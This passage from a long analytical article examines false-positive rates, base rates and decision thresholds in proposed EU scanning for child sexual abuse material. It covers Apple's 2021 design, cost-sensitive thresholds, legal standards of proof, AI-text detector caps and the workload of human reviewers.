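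The European Parliament wants to go further and scan only specific users, with a judge's approval. This would raise the base rate far more, for the same reason that the polygraph did much better on criminal suspects than on a whole staff. But it would miss offenders whom nobody suspects, and ECLAG, which supports broad scanning, argues that there are many of them. It cites a survey in which 83% of young people aged 11 to 17 who had been sexually assaulted by a peer had told no one. It also argues that companies cannot know where the risk is until they look. When Facebook stopped scanning in the EU for ten months in 2021, the amount of CSAM found and removed fell by 58%, according to ECLAG. That drop is good evidence that users' reports do not replace scanning, but it does not measure how many children were identified or how many innocent items the scanning flagged.

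### The WhatsApp calculation

The letter of May 2024 used WhatsApp as its example. Its users send 140 billion messages a day. Suppose that detectors test only one message in a hundred and wrongly flag one innocent message in a thousand:

140 billion × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1.4 million false flags a day

The multiplication is correct, so any dispute must be about the three inputs.

The 140 billion is a worldwide figure, but an EU law would mainly affect people in the EU. *Chat control decoded*, by researchers at bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital transformation, puts the number of messages sent in the EU at ten billion a day. With the letter's other two assumptions, that gives 100,000 false flags a day. bidt gets the same result by applying a false positive rate of 0.001% to all ten billion messages. The results match because a thousandth of a hundredth is 0.001%. However, bidt describes its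 rate as the highest an effective system could have, while the letter's rate is meant as an optimistic guess about real detectors.

The share of messages tested, one in a hundred, is also a guess, and it depends on what the law covers. A detector for unknown CSAM needs to examine only pictures and videos, but a detector for grooming has to examine text. That could mean testing nearly every message, which would produce up to a hundred times as many false flags at the same error rate.

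The false positive rate of 0.1% matters most. The signatories thought it was much lower than any known detector's rate, but Thorn's published totals suggest they may have been too pessimistic about images. If Thorn's classifiers examined every file that passed through Safer, they wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, the 100 million EU messages tested each day would produce up to 2,000 false flags, rather than the 100,000 expected at 0.1%.

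For images, the claim that most flags would be false depends on the base rate and the classifier's false positive rate, and nobody has measured either well. At Microsoft's base rate, those 100 million messages contain about 270 violations, of which a classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag 243. Precision would be 0.24% with the letter's false positive rate and about 11% with Thorn's. But Microsoft's figure counts only the violations Microsoft found. If the real base rate were ten times as high, precision with Thorn's false positive rate would be 55%, and most flags would be true. The claim that there would be many false alarms is safer, since even Thorn's rate would produce 2,000 a day, or 730,000 a year.

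The 2023 letter's prediction of millions of errors a day from a single app had less support. The Canadian Centre asked what the prediction was based on, given the letter's complaint that there had been no open and objective evaluation of the technology. The question was fair, because two million errors a day would require a false positive rate of 1 in 5,000 even if that one app carried all ten billion of the EU's daily messages.

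WhatsApp's messages are end-to-end encrypted, so the company could check them only by *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's phone examines a message before encrypting it. The calculation therefore applies to the Commission's 2022 proposal. The current interim rules do not allow companies to use client-side scanning.

### From messages to people

A rate of one false flag per 100,000 messages sounds tiny to someone thinking about a single message. But people send messages all year. If each innocent message has an independent chance f of a false flag, a person who sends n of them has this chance of at least one:

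1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 innocent messages, someone who sends 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day, has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag in a year and a 63% chance over ten years. The one-year chance is 1% for someone who sends 1,000 messages a year and 39% for someone who sends 50,000.

bidt's ten billion messages a day, shared equally among the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, come to about 8,100 each per year. At one error per 100,000 messages, 7.8% of them, or 35 million people, would have at least one message wrongly flagged in the first year.

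"One error in 100,000" and "one innocent person in thirteen" can thus describe the same system. A reviewer's workload should be measured in flags, but the risk of a wrongful accusation should be measured per person over a stated period, such as a day, a year or a lifetime.

The calculation assumes that errors are spread at random, but some people send far more pictures that confuse a classifier than others do. The same number of false flags would then fall on fewer people, several to each, so the figure of 35 million is probably too high. This uneven distribution also weakens one of the most obvious remedies.

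### Waiting for several flags

That remedy is to act only when a person has accumulated several flags. The 2024 letter responded to similar amendments, under which software would have decided who was a "person of interest". The signatories argued that reducing WhatsApp's false alarms from 1.4 million to the hundreds would take at least five repetitions, using different and statistically independent images or detectors.

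Five is more than we need if the repetitions are independent detectors examining the same picture. A second detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would reduce 1.4 million false flags a day to 1,400, and a third would leave one or two. The number makes more sense if we count flags on different pictures from the same person. Suppose that three billion people use the service equally, and that the system reports anyone who collects enough flags within a year. With the letter's other assumptions, the numbers of innocent people reported would be:

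| Flags needed | Innocent people per year | Per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 million | 1.3 million |
| 2 | 39 million | 107,000 |
| 3 | 2.2 million | 6,000 |
| 4 | 92,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 9 |

Requiring four flags would bring the daily figure into the hundreds, so requiring five is about right, with a small margin. But some people send far more messages than others. A user who sends ten times the average has a 3% chance of collecting five false flags in a year. If 1% of the three billion users were that active, about 900,000 of them would reach five flags in a year, which would eliminate the margin.

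Clustering has an even larger effect. The next table compares two ways of distributing the same number of errors, again for people who send 10,000 messages a year, with an average of one false flag per 100,000 messages.

| Share of innocent people with | Errors spread at random | All errors on 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false flag | 9.5% | 1% |
| At least two | 0.47% | 1% |
| At least five | 1 in 13 million | 0.97% |

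Requiring five flags protects almost everyone if errors are random, but if all the errors fall on the same 1% of people, those people average ten false flags each and almost all of them reach five. That case is extreme, but even if only half the errors fell on that 1%, about 0.6% of all innocent people would still get at least five false flags.

A classifier's errors are likely to cluster in this way because it classifies a picture by its contents. Breyer mentions families sharing holiday photographs, teenagers in consensual relationships and doctors exchanging medical images. A father who sends his parents one picture of a toddler in the bath will probably send more, and whatever caused the classifier to wrongly flag the first may cause it to flag the others. In that case, a fifth flag adds little evidence to the first.

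A second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pictures overall, but 30% of the innocent pictures that the first one wrongly flagged. Requiring both to flag a picture would reduce 1.4 million false flags to 420,000, rather than the 1,400 expected if their errors were independent. A developer can measure this overlap by running both detectors on the same innocent pictures. Without that test, there is no basis for multiplying their error rates.

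Requiring several flags also means missing more offenders. If the system needs five, a person who sends four abuse pictures will not be caught. One who sends exactly five has only a 59% chance of being caught by a classifier with 90% sensitivity, even if its misses are independent. The 2024 letter argued that once email and other messaging services were included, the number of repetitions needed would grow until the scanning did little to restrict the sharing of CSAM. Whether this follows depends on how many files offenders send. The system is less likely to miss a collector, who may send hundreds, than somebody who sends a single picture of a child they are abusing.

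### Apple's 2021 design

Apple announced a detailed version of this idea in August 2021. iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, against a list of fingerprints of known CSAM, and would not look for unknown material. Apple would include a fingerprint only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, which gave some protection against one organisation listing a picture by mistake.

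The phone attached an encrypted record to each upload. Cryptography prevented Apple from reading the records of matching pictures until an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. After that, a second fingerprinting program on Apple's servers would check the matches, and a person would then review low-resolution copies before Apple reported anyone. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Across a billion accounts, that would be fewer than one wrongly flagged account every thousand years.

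The figure is plausible if errors are independent. In Apple's tests, 100 million innocent photographs produced three false matches, or about one in 33 million. Suppose the true rate were 30 times higher, at roughly one in a million. For a person with 10,000 photographs, a threshold of five matches would keep the risk of being wrongly flagged below one in a trillion. With a threshold of 30, the risk would be about 1 in 35 trillion even for a person with five million photographs.

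The calculation's result would hold even if the error rate were much higher, but it is much less robust to errors that occur together. A phone can take dozens of nearly identical frames in a few seconds. Their fingerprints will be nearly identical too, so if one frame matches a listed picture by accident, many of the others may as well. So thirty matches from one burst are closer to one coincidence than to thirty. A designer can deal with this by counting a group of similar pictures as one match, or by requiring matches to different entries on the list. The second fingerprinting program also helps if it fails on different pictures. An attacker who builds innocent-looking pictures to match the list is a separate problem, because those matches are not accidental.

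Accidental matches between fingerprints mostly have nothing to do with whether a picture shows a child, so they are much closer to random than a classifier's mistakes, which is why a threshold suits hash matching. Applying Apple's method to a classifier for unknown material could not achieve an error rate of one in a trillion, because the classifier would repeatedly flag parents of small children.

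The drawback was that Apple would have learned nothing about an account with only a handful of known abuse pictures. The design also never ran on real traffic. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, although the 2023 letter called it the only deployment of client-side scanning in the free world.

### What child-protection groups answer

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection complains that the scientists keep referring to an "acceptable number" of errors without specifying one, and it suspects that readers are supposed to assume zero. The missing number is a real gap, because nobody can show that 2,000 or 100,000 false flags a day are too many without judging how much harm a false flag does and how much good a true one does. The Centre is less fair in suggesting zero. The signatories' acceptable number cannot have been zero, because they accepted scanning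 of people under suspicion, which would also produce some false flags.

The Canadian Centre compares scanning with radar guns, airport scanners and sniffer dogs, all of which make mistakes that society tolerates and designs procedures around. ECLAG makes the same point about speed cameras. The strength of the comparison depends on the check that follows the alarm. An airport officer can usually settle the matter by opening the suspicious bag, which takes a minute while the passenger waits, but polygraph screening had no such follow-up.

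Human review can do the same job for many pictures. A person can easily tell a flower from an abused child, and a reviewer's mistakes have little in common with a classifier's. ECLAG adds that under the proposal a new EU centre would assess the reports and keep unfounded ones from reaching the police. Further checks could therefore remove most of the obvious mistakes from what the police receive, so the premise that they cannot repair the errors is too strong. They would work less well on conversations whose meaning depends on who is talking, and on pictures of older teenagers, whose ages, bidt notes, are often hard even for people to judge.

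Review protects people from a false accusation, but it does nothing for those who object to a stranger opening their family photographs. bidt warns that people may censor themselves if they know that moderators could read their innocent chats. Anyone who thinks that opening a private message is harmful in itself will see every false flag as a harm, however good the reviewers are.

The Canadian Centre's best empirical point is that critics made the same predictions about PhotoDNA, and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized." It says it detects and removes tens of thousands of images a day with hash matching. The record supports this reply for known files. Google's reviewers, for example, rejected only a tiny share of its hash matches. The reply still needs some caution because much of the Canadian Centre's experience comes from Project Arachnid, which searches the web for known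 images and asks hosts to remove them. A mistake there may take down an innocent picture, but it does not send the police a report on somebody's private messages.

PhotoDNA's record is very weak evidence about classifiers, which have no list to match against. The European Commission's finding that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm automatic flags has the same limit, because it rests mostly on Google's hash matching. Neither does much to support scanning for new pictures or grooming.

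For unknown material, ECLAG replies that developers train classifiers on confirmed CSAM, adult pornography and legal pictures, so that they learn to distinguish abuse from a baby in the bath, and that a company can set its threshold extremely high. The threshold is a good answer to the claim that the false positive rate cannot be made low enough, since raising the threshold can bring that rate down to any level. ECLAG also says that developers tune their tools for very high precision "to ensure that all children suffering sexual abuse are effectively protected." But a classifier with a higher threshold will miss more abused children, a trade-off that ECLAG itself describes a few lines earlier.

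The scientists had also written that new abuse material is discovered through users' complaints rather than AI. The Canadian Centre replied that Google's classifier processes millions of images a year, and that Google and its partners presumably use it because it finds such material. That is reasonable evidence that the tool is useful, but the number of images processed doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong.

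The replies are weakest for grooming. bidt contrasts the 0.001% error rate it considers necessary with an internal Commission estimate from 2022 of 5% to 10%. If the estimate refers to the share of innocent messages flagged, scanning ten billion messages a day would produce at least 500 million false flags daily. If it refers to the share of flags that are wrong, at least 90% of flags would be correct. A legislator would need to know which one the Commission meant, because the two readings support opposite policies.

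### The law in December 2026

The negotiations have moved far from the 2022 proposal. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, settled on a position with no duty to scan. bidt reports that companies could keep scanning voluntarily, that the law could count this as a way of reducing risk, and that the Commission would have to examine whether compulsory orders were necessary and feasible in future.

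Voluntary scanning has so far depended on the temporary law whose results the Commission reviewed. That law expired in April 2026. According to ntv's *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle* (2026), Parliament first voted against scanning private chats, then approved it on 9 July after its president put the matter back on the agenda. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) identifies the renewed rules as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which is valid until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications.

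The talks on a permanent law are stuck on the two choices that Wilde distinguishes, whom to scan and what to look for. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament insists on searches of specific users, with a judge's permission, for known material only. That position would raise the base rate and avoid classifiers for unknown material. Governments are far apart, both from Parliament and from each other, according to anoni.net's summary of a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine want companies to be free to look for known material, new material and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known material.

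Neither side has had much room to compromise. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that, after negotiations on 29 September, the Irish presidency of the Council noted that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

The negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, but this could still change. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning, which takes place on the user's device. *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor*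 (Fazi, 2026), an opinion piece, reports on a leaked draft that would let an independent administrative authority, without a court's involvement, order a provider to scan all its users' private messages. The draft would still exempt encrypted messages, but Fazi notes that it does not rule out client-side scanning.

The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. Neither Reuter, writing late that afternoon, nor Fazi, in an article of 5 December, reported a decision. Reuter thought it far from certain that the negotiators would finish at their next meeting, on 8 December. If the talks fail, the interim rules will continue to apply until April 2028. Alexandersson explains in another post that, from 1 February 2027, companies using those rules must publish their error rates and their numbers of hits and false positives.

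## Weighing false alarms against misses

To judge whether 2,000 false flags a day are too many, we need to know the *error cost*, which is the harm a single error does, as well as the error rate, which is how often errors occur. Two services may both flag 0.1% of innocent items, but a false flag may take up five seconds of a reviewer's time on one and cause a user to lose their account on the other. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a paper on classifiers whose errors are unequally bad, counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money.

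### The decision rule

Suppose that, on all the evidence, an item has probability p of being a violation. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against an innocent item and C_FN the cost of missing a real violation. Acting does harm only if the item is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

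p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the company should act when a violation is more likely than not. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of a violation is above 1/101, or just under 1%, even though some of those items are almost 99% likely to be innocent. Banks reason this way about card payments. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

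The base rate b affects the decision through p. Using the odds form of Bayes' theorem, we can restate the rule as a minimum likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b

At Microsoft's base rate of 2.7 per million, the last fraction is about 370,000. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, acting on an item is worthwhile only if the evidence is more than about 3,700 times as likely for a violation as for an innocent item. The imaginary classifier from the first section has a likelihood ratio of 900, too low by a factor of about four. Acting on all its flags would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 410 times as bad as a false alarm.

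The minimum applies to the least suspicious item the company acts on, not to the average one. Good overall precision does not show that the threshold is high enough, because items that score far above it come with much stronger evidence and raise precision. A company whose flags are right half the time may still be acting on some items with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being violations.

Classifier scores can also mislead whoever applies the rule. Many classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but it is at best accurate for the base rate in the training data. Elkan derived a formula for converting it to another base rate, which assumes that violations and innocent items each look the same as they did in training. If half the training pictures were violations, a score of 0.99 means about a 1 in 3,700 chance of a violation on Microsoft's traffic. An item would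 need a score above 0.9997 to reach the 1% threshold.

The simple rule sets the cost of correct decisions to zero. Legal scholars have disputed this since the 1960s, when two of them first used the rule to work out how sure a jury should be. Jellema reviews the argument in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2025). A fuller version replaces C_FP with the difference in value between wrongly acting and rightly leaving someone alone, and C_FN with the difference between missing a violation and catching it. In one of Jellema's examples, a false conviction is worth −10, a false acquittal −1, a true conviction +1 and a true acquittal 0. The differences are 10 and 2, so the threshold is 83%, compared with 91% under the simple rule. Other proposals that make a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal give thresholds from 55% to 95%.

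The safest way to define the cost of either error is as the difference between what happens with the error and what would have happened without it. The cost of a miss is then the harm that catching the violation would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the abuse itself. A picture of abuse that ended years ago and a picture of a child who is being abused now are both violations, but finding the second can prevent far more harm.

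### One classifier, several thresholds

A company can set a different threshold for each way of responding to a flag. This table applies the rule to five responses at Microsoft's base rate. The costs are invented, and a miss costs 1,000 in every row.

| Response | Cost if the person is innocent | Act above this probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer opens the item | 1 | 0.1% | 370 |
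| The sender gets a warning | 5 | 0.5% | 1,900 |
| The service blocks the message | 20 | 2% | 7,400 |
| The service bans the account | 500 | 33% | 185,000 |
| The company reports the user to the police | 10,000 | 91% | 3.7 million |

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 900 justifies opening the item but none of the other responses. The reviewer's judgement then adds evidence, but it would need a likelihood ratio of about 4,100, on top of the classifier's 900, to justify a referral to the police.

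These thresholds hold only if every response prevents the same amount of harm. If a warning prevented a tenth as much harm as a ban, its threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 5%.

Cybercrime prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia accept false positive rates of 5% to 7% from their research classifiers because, Wilde reports, missing something is the greater risk when they examine seized evidence. Police seize the devices on reasonable suspicion, so the base rate is high, and a false alarm means only that an investigator glances at a picture the police already hold.

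A seized drive might hold 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are CSAM. A classifier that catches 99% of the CSAM and has a false positive rate of 5% to 7% would flag 990 of the CSAM pictures and between 4,950 and 6,930 innocent ones. The investigator would open about 6,000 to 8,000 pictures instead of 100,000. Raising the threshold to halve the false alarms would save three to five hours at five seconds a picture, but the classifier might then miss a picture of a child whom nobody has identified. The same error rates would be indefensible if every flag closed somebody's account.

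Criminal courts, by contrast, apply the same standard to war crimes as to petty theft, as Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, would let the threshold rise with the punishment. He sets the cost of a false acquittal at 1 and the cost of a false conviction at s, the severity of the undeserved punishment, so the threshold is s / (s + 1). With Dutch maximum sentences, and three years in prison counted as one unit of severity, the threshold is 0.91 for murder and about 0.57 for theft. He offers these figures only as a proof of concept.

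*One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (Epps, 2016) quotes a good objection from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow to raising the threshold for grave crimes. A graver crime also makes a wrongful acquittal worse, and multiplying the harm of both errors by the same factor does not change the threshold. Günther avoids this objection by counting only whether defendants get what they deserve and leaving out benefits such as deterrence. His account therefore fits scanning poorly, because the main purpose of scanning is to prevent harm. But the objection has less force against graded responses to content. A company can respond to the same suspected picture with anything from a second look to a police report, so the harm done by a false alarm varies far more than the harm the company is trying to prevent.

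### A fixed cap on false positives

An institution that cannot estimate the harm from misses can set a limit on false alarms, then catch as much as it can within that limit. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested this approach on programs that detect AI-written text. They collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote a counterpart of similar length.

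Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, an older open-source one. Each detector has its own scoring scale, so the same threshold is not equally strict on all of them. They therefore chose a "policy cap", a maximum false positive rate, and set each detector's threshold to meet it. The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector then missed, as a range across the four models.

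| Cap on false positives | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.8–23% | 100% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

GPTZero's false positive rate was about 0.7% at every threshold tested between 0.1 and 0.9. It could meet a 0.5% cap only by flagging no text at all, so it went from catching nearly all AI-generated text to catching none. Moving a threshold trades false alarms for misses only if the classifier's scores are spread out enough.

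Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, at which Pangram missed 1% to 2% of AI passages. But 1,992 human passages are too few to test such a cap. One false flag among them gives a rate of 0.05%, which is the rate Pangram had, and even with no false flags, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% by the rule of three. They also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new text.

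A cap on false positives holds only for the kind of innocent text used to set it. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that when an AI model made extremely minor edits to human writing, GPTZero flagged 65% of the edited samples and Pangram flagged 43%. These flags are false positives only if the institution allows such edits. The false positive rate also depends on how the institution interprets a detector's results. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted "mixed" ones as AI use.

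The miss rate also varies with the material. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors Pangram and GPTZero. Neither flagged any of 495 human passages, but they missed 10% and 11%, respectively, of AI passages that imitated a particular author's style.

A cap on the false-positive rate limits the risk to each innocent person without requiring anyone to put a number on how bad a miss is. It does not limit how many people face that risk. At 0.5%, a school that checks 200 honest essays should expect one false flag, while Microsoft would have had 48 million in 2024. An institution that chooses a 0.5% cap over a 5% cap has still decided that the extra misses are worth accepting.

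### Can the two harms share one scale?

The decision rule requires a ratio between the two costs, but the abuse of a child and the ruin of an innocent person's reputation are very different harms. Asking people for the ratio doesn't settle it. In a survey Jellema cites about restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the simple rule, the patients' ratio gives a threshold of 99.3% and the doctors' gives 12.5%.

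A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, can reply that a company makes this comparison whenever it chooses a threshold. A company that acts at a probability of 1% is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not it has written that number down. The ratio describes the company's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the two harms have a common unit, because people sometimes have to choose between things they can't measure against each other. The ratio is still useful for checking consistency, since a company that uses 99 in one product and 2 in another should be able to explain why.

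Jellema suggests adjusting the error costs and the threshold until each seems reasonable in light of the other. He tries this on an imaginary law that would detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. He first assumed that releasing a dangerous person was ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gave a threshold of about 10%. That seemed far too low. He then noticed that the factor of ten came from a remark comparing a three-day detention with a killing. When he treated wrongful release as only slightly worse than wrongful detention, the threshold rose to about 50%.

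He had a reason for changing the inputs, though a sceptic could say he changed them until he got the answer he wanted. Anyone who rejects the new threshold can see which assumption to dispute.

People who weigh false alarms against misses very differently can still reach the same decision. The patients' and doctors' ratios differ by a factor of about 1,000. If the two groups applied their ratios to banning users at Microsoft's base rate, the doctors would require a likelihood ratio of about 53,000 and the patients one of about 52 million. Neither group would ban a user because of a single flag with a likelihood ratio of 900.

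### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Lawyers often turn this into a threshold for how probable guilt must be to convict. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the simple rule puts that threshold at 10/11, or about 91%.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) showed that this threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not just ten to one. The ratio depends on how well juries tell guilty from innocent defendants and on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose that 900 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and another 100 are each 10% likely. A court with a 91% threshold convicts the first group and acquits the second. On average it convicts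 45 innocent people and acquits 10 guilty ones, even though it applies the threshold correctly every time. Likewise, a law that required ten misses for every false accusation would not determine where a company should set its threshold.

Few people care about the exact number. Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, calls the ratio unimportant and takes the maxim to express a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. Kaplow, in *Burden of Proof* (2012), rejects even that preference as a starting point. He argues that such a formula would be absurd in medicine, where a doctor should weigh the benefit of treatment to the sick against its harm to the healthy. But a patient usually accepts the risk of needless treatment for the sake of their own health, whereas a father whose holiday photograph leads to a police report is harmed for the sake of protecting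 somebody else's child.

The rights-based argument starts from that difference. It holds that punishing an innocent person wrongs them, and that benefits to others do not make up for it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision rule would allow a company to ban people who are almost 99% likely to be innocent. Günther's account rules this out for courts. A false conviction always involves some undeserved punishment and a false acquittal involves none, so his threshold for conviction can never fall below 50%.

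The right cannot exclude all risk of error, since no court could then convict anyone. Blackstone accepted a finite ratio. A more workable rule would forbid banning or reporting anyone who is probably innocent, however great the expected benefit, but allow milder responses on weaker evidence. This would not satisfy people who think opening a private message also violates a right.

A presumption of innocence doesn't remove the need for a base rate either. Günther would have a judge who requires a 90% probability of guilt start from 10%, and convict if the evidence is more than 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent. He rejects starting from statistics, partly because different judges would choose different comparison groups. His 10% may suit defendants whom the police already had other reasons to suspect, but it is far too high for someone found by scanning everybody.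 If the only evidence were a flag with a likelihood ratio of 900, a judge who started from 10% would conclude that the person was 99% likely to be guilty, when only about one in 410 such flags would be right.

Utilitarians can reject punishing people who are probably innocent, since it would cause fear and distrust. They may also prefer a firm limit on such punishment because officials are bad at estimating costs. But unlike believers in rights, they would lift the limit if the consequences clearly favoured doing so.

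Epps argued in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) that protecting innocent people too strongly may hurt them. He claimed that lawyers defend Blackstone's principle by thinking about single cases and ignore its effects on the whole system. If courts convict less often, legislators may make sentences harsher to maintain deterrence, and some innocent people will serve them. If crime rises, there will be more trials, so the number of false convictions could rise even as their rate falls.

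Johnson replied that many of these pressures would exist anyway. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur argued that being convicted at all affects a person's well-being much more than the length of the sentence does. Epps conceded in 2016 that he had shown only that the principle could plausibly harm innocent people on balance, not that it does, and he thought it would be premature to change the law. Utilitarians therefore have no clear reason yet to abandon the principle.

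According to Epps, a conviction does more damage to someone's later life if people believe that courts rarely punish the innocent. Similarly, fewer people will believe a user who protests innocence after being flagged by a "99.9% accurate" scanning system. A lower error rate could therefore make each remaining false alarm more harmful.

### Who pays for each error

The decision rule finds the best threshold for everyone only if the person applying it counts everyone's costs. Elkan's example of a bank shows the difference this makes. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. It values stopping a fraud at $20, and annoying an honest customer by refusing a payment costs it $20. For a $1,000 payment, the bank is $40 worse off if it refuses a legitimate payment than if it approves it, and $1,020 worse off if it approves a fraudulent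 payment than if it refuses it. It should therefore refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%. If the customer is a traveller who would lose another $200 because she couldn't pay for a hotel, including her loss raises the threshold to 19%.

Online services can face the same problem. In the table of responses above, a wrongful ban does half as much harm as a miss, so the threshold for a ban is 33%. Suppose the law makes the company pay the full cost of each miss, but a wrongful ban costs it only a lost subscription, worth a hundredth of the harm to the user. The company's threshold then drops to 0.5%, and it will also ban people whose chance of having done anything wrong is between 0.5% and 33%, most of whom are innocent.

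Without such a law, the company may instead have an incentive to flag too little. A missed picture harms a child but may cost the company nothing, while flagging means paying reviewers and losing revenue from banned customers. Penalties for misses can correct this, but they encourage over-flagging if false alarms still cost the company little. The direction of the effect can be inferred from these incentives, but its size depends on how likely the company is to be caught and how much it values its reputation.

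Lawmakers can discourage false alarms by requiring companies to offer compensation or a prompt appeal. The European Commission notes that the EU's original interim law on scanning required companies to correct the consequences of occasional errors without delay. Such a duty gives companies a reason to care about wrongful bans that come to light, but much less reason to care when a reviewer opens and closes an innocent photograph without the sender knowing.

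## Human review and its limits

The usual safeguard against false flags is to have a person review flagged content before anything serious happens. This review is a second test with its own sensitivity and false positive rate, and reviewers have limited time.

The imaginary classifier from the first section flags 23,400 real pictures and 9.6 million innocent ones. Suppose reviewers open all of them and confirm 95% of the real ones. The precision of what they confirm then depends on how often they wrongly confirm an innocent picture:

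| Innocent flags wrongly confirmed | False confirmations | True confirmations | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96,000 | 22,230 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,600 | 22,230 | 70% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960 | 22,230 | 96% |

Even if reviewers wrongly confirm only one in a thousand of the innocent pictures they see, three in ten of the confirmed pictures would be innocent. The errors that remain after review will mostly be hard cases, such as pictures of older teenagers. Reviewers also reject some real violations. If the classifier catches 90% of violations and reviewers confirm 95% of those, the two together catch 85.5%.

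### How many reviewers

The workload is a simple product:

minutes of review = items × flag rate × minutes per flag

If a classifier flagged 0.1% of Microsoft's 9.6 billion items a year, it would produce 9.6 million flags. Reviewing each for one minute would take 160,000 hours, the work of about 90 full-time reviewers at 1,800 hours a year. Seven or eight reviewers could handle them at five seconds each, but an hour each, which a police inquiry might easily take, would require over 5,000.

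A large company can afford 90 reviewers, who only have to decide whether a picture breaks a rule. The police also have to find out who sent it, where that person lives and whether a child is in danger now. A company can therefore handle a number of false flags that would overwhelm the police. How many reach the police depends on how accurately the company's reviewers judge them. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed one innocent picture in 100, the police would receive 96,000 false referrals, enough to occupy 53 investigators for a year at an hour per referral.

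A fixed number of reviewers can find fewer violations when the classifier is more sensitive. Suppose the company has time to open only a million of its 9.6 million flags. If reviewers pick them at random, they will find about 2,400 of the 26,000 real pictures. If a stricter threshold caught only half of the real pictures but wrongly flagged just one innocent item in 10,000, there would be about 973,000 flags. The reviewers could open all of them and would find up to 13,000 real pictures. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first has much the same effect as raising the threshold, provided that items with higher scores are more likely to be real violations.

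### Prosecutors and police in Europe

In North Rhine-Westphalia, 13 specialised prosecutors at ZAC NRW handle CSAM cases. Wilde reports that they are working at capacity and that in 2025 they completed roughly 11,600 investigations against identified suspects and 3,200 against unidentified ones. That is about 1,140 investigations per prosecutor, or about 95 minutes for each investigation if a prosecutor works 1,800 hours a year. They can't easily borrow colleagues, because the state's prosecution offices have a record 299,964 open investigations of all kinds (Bongers and Müller-Witt, 2026, *Wie hoch ist die Anzahl der unerledigten Ermittlungsverfahren in Nordrhein-Westfalen?*, a question to the state parliament).

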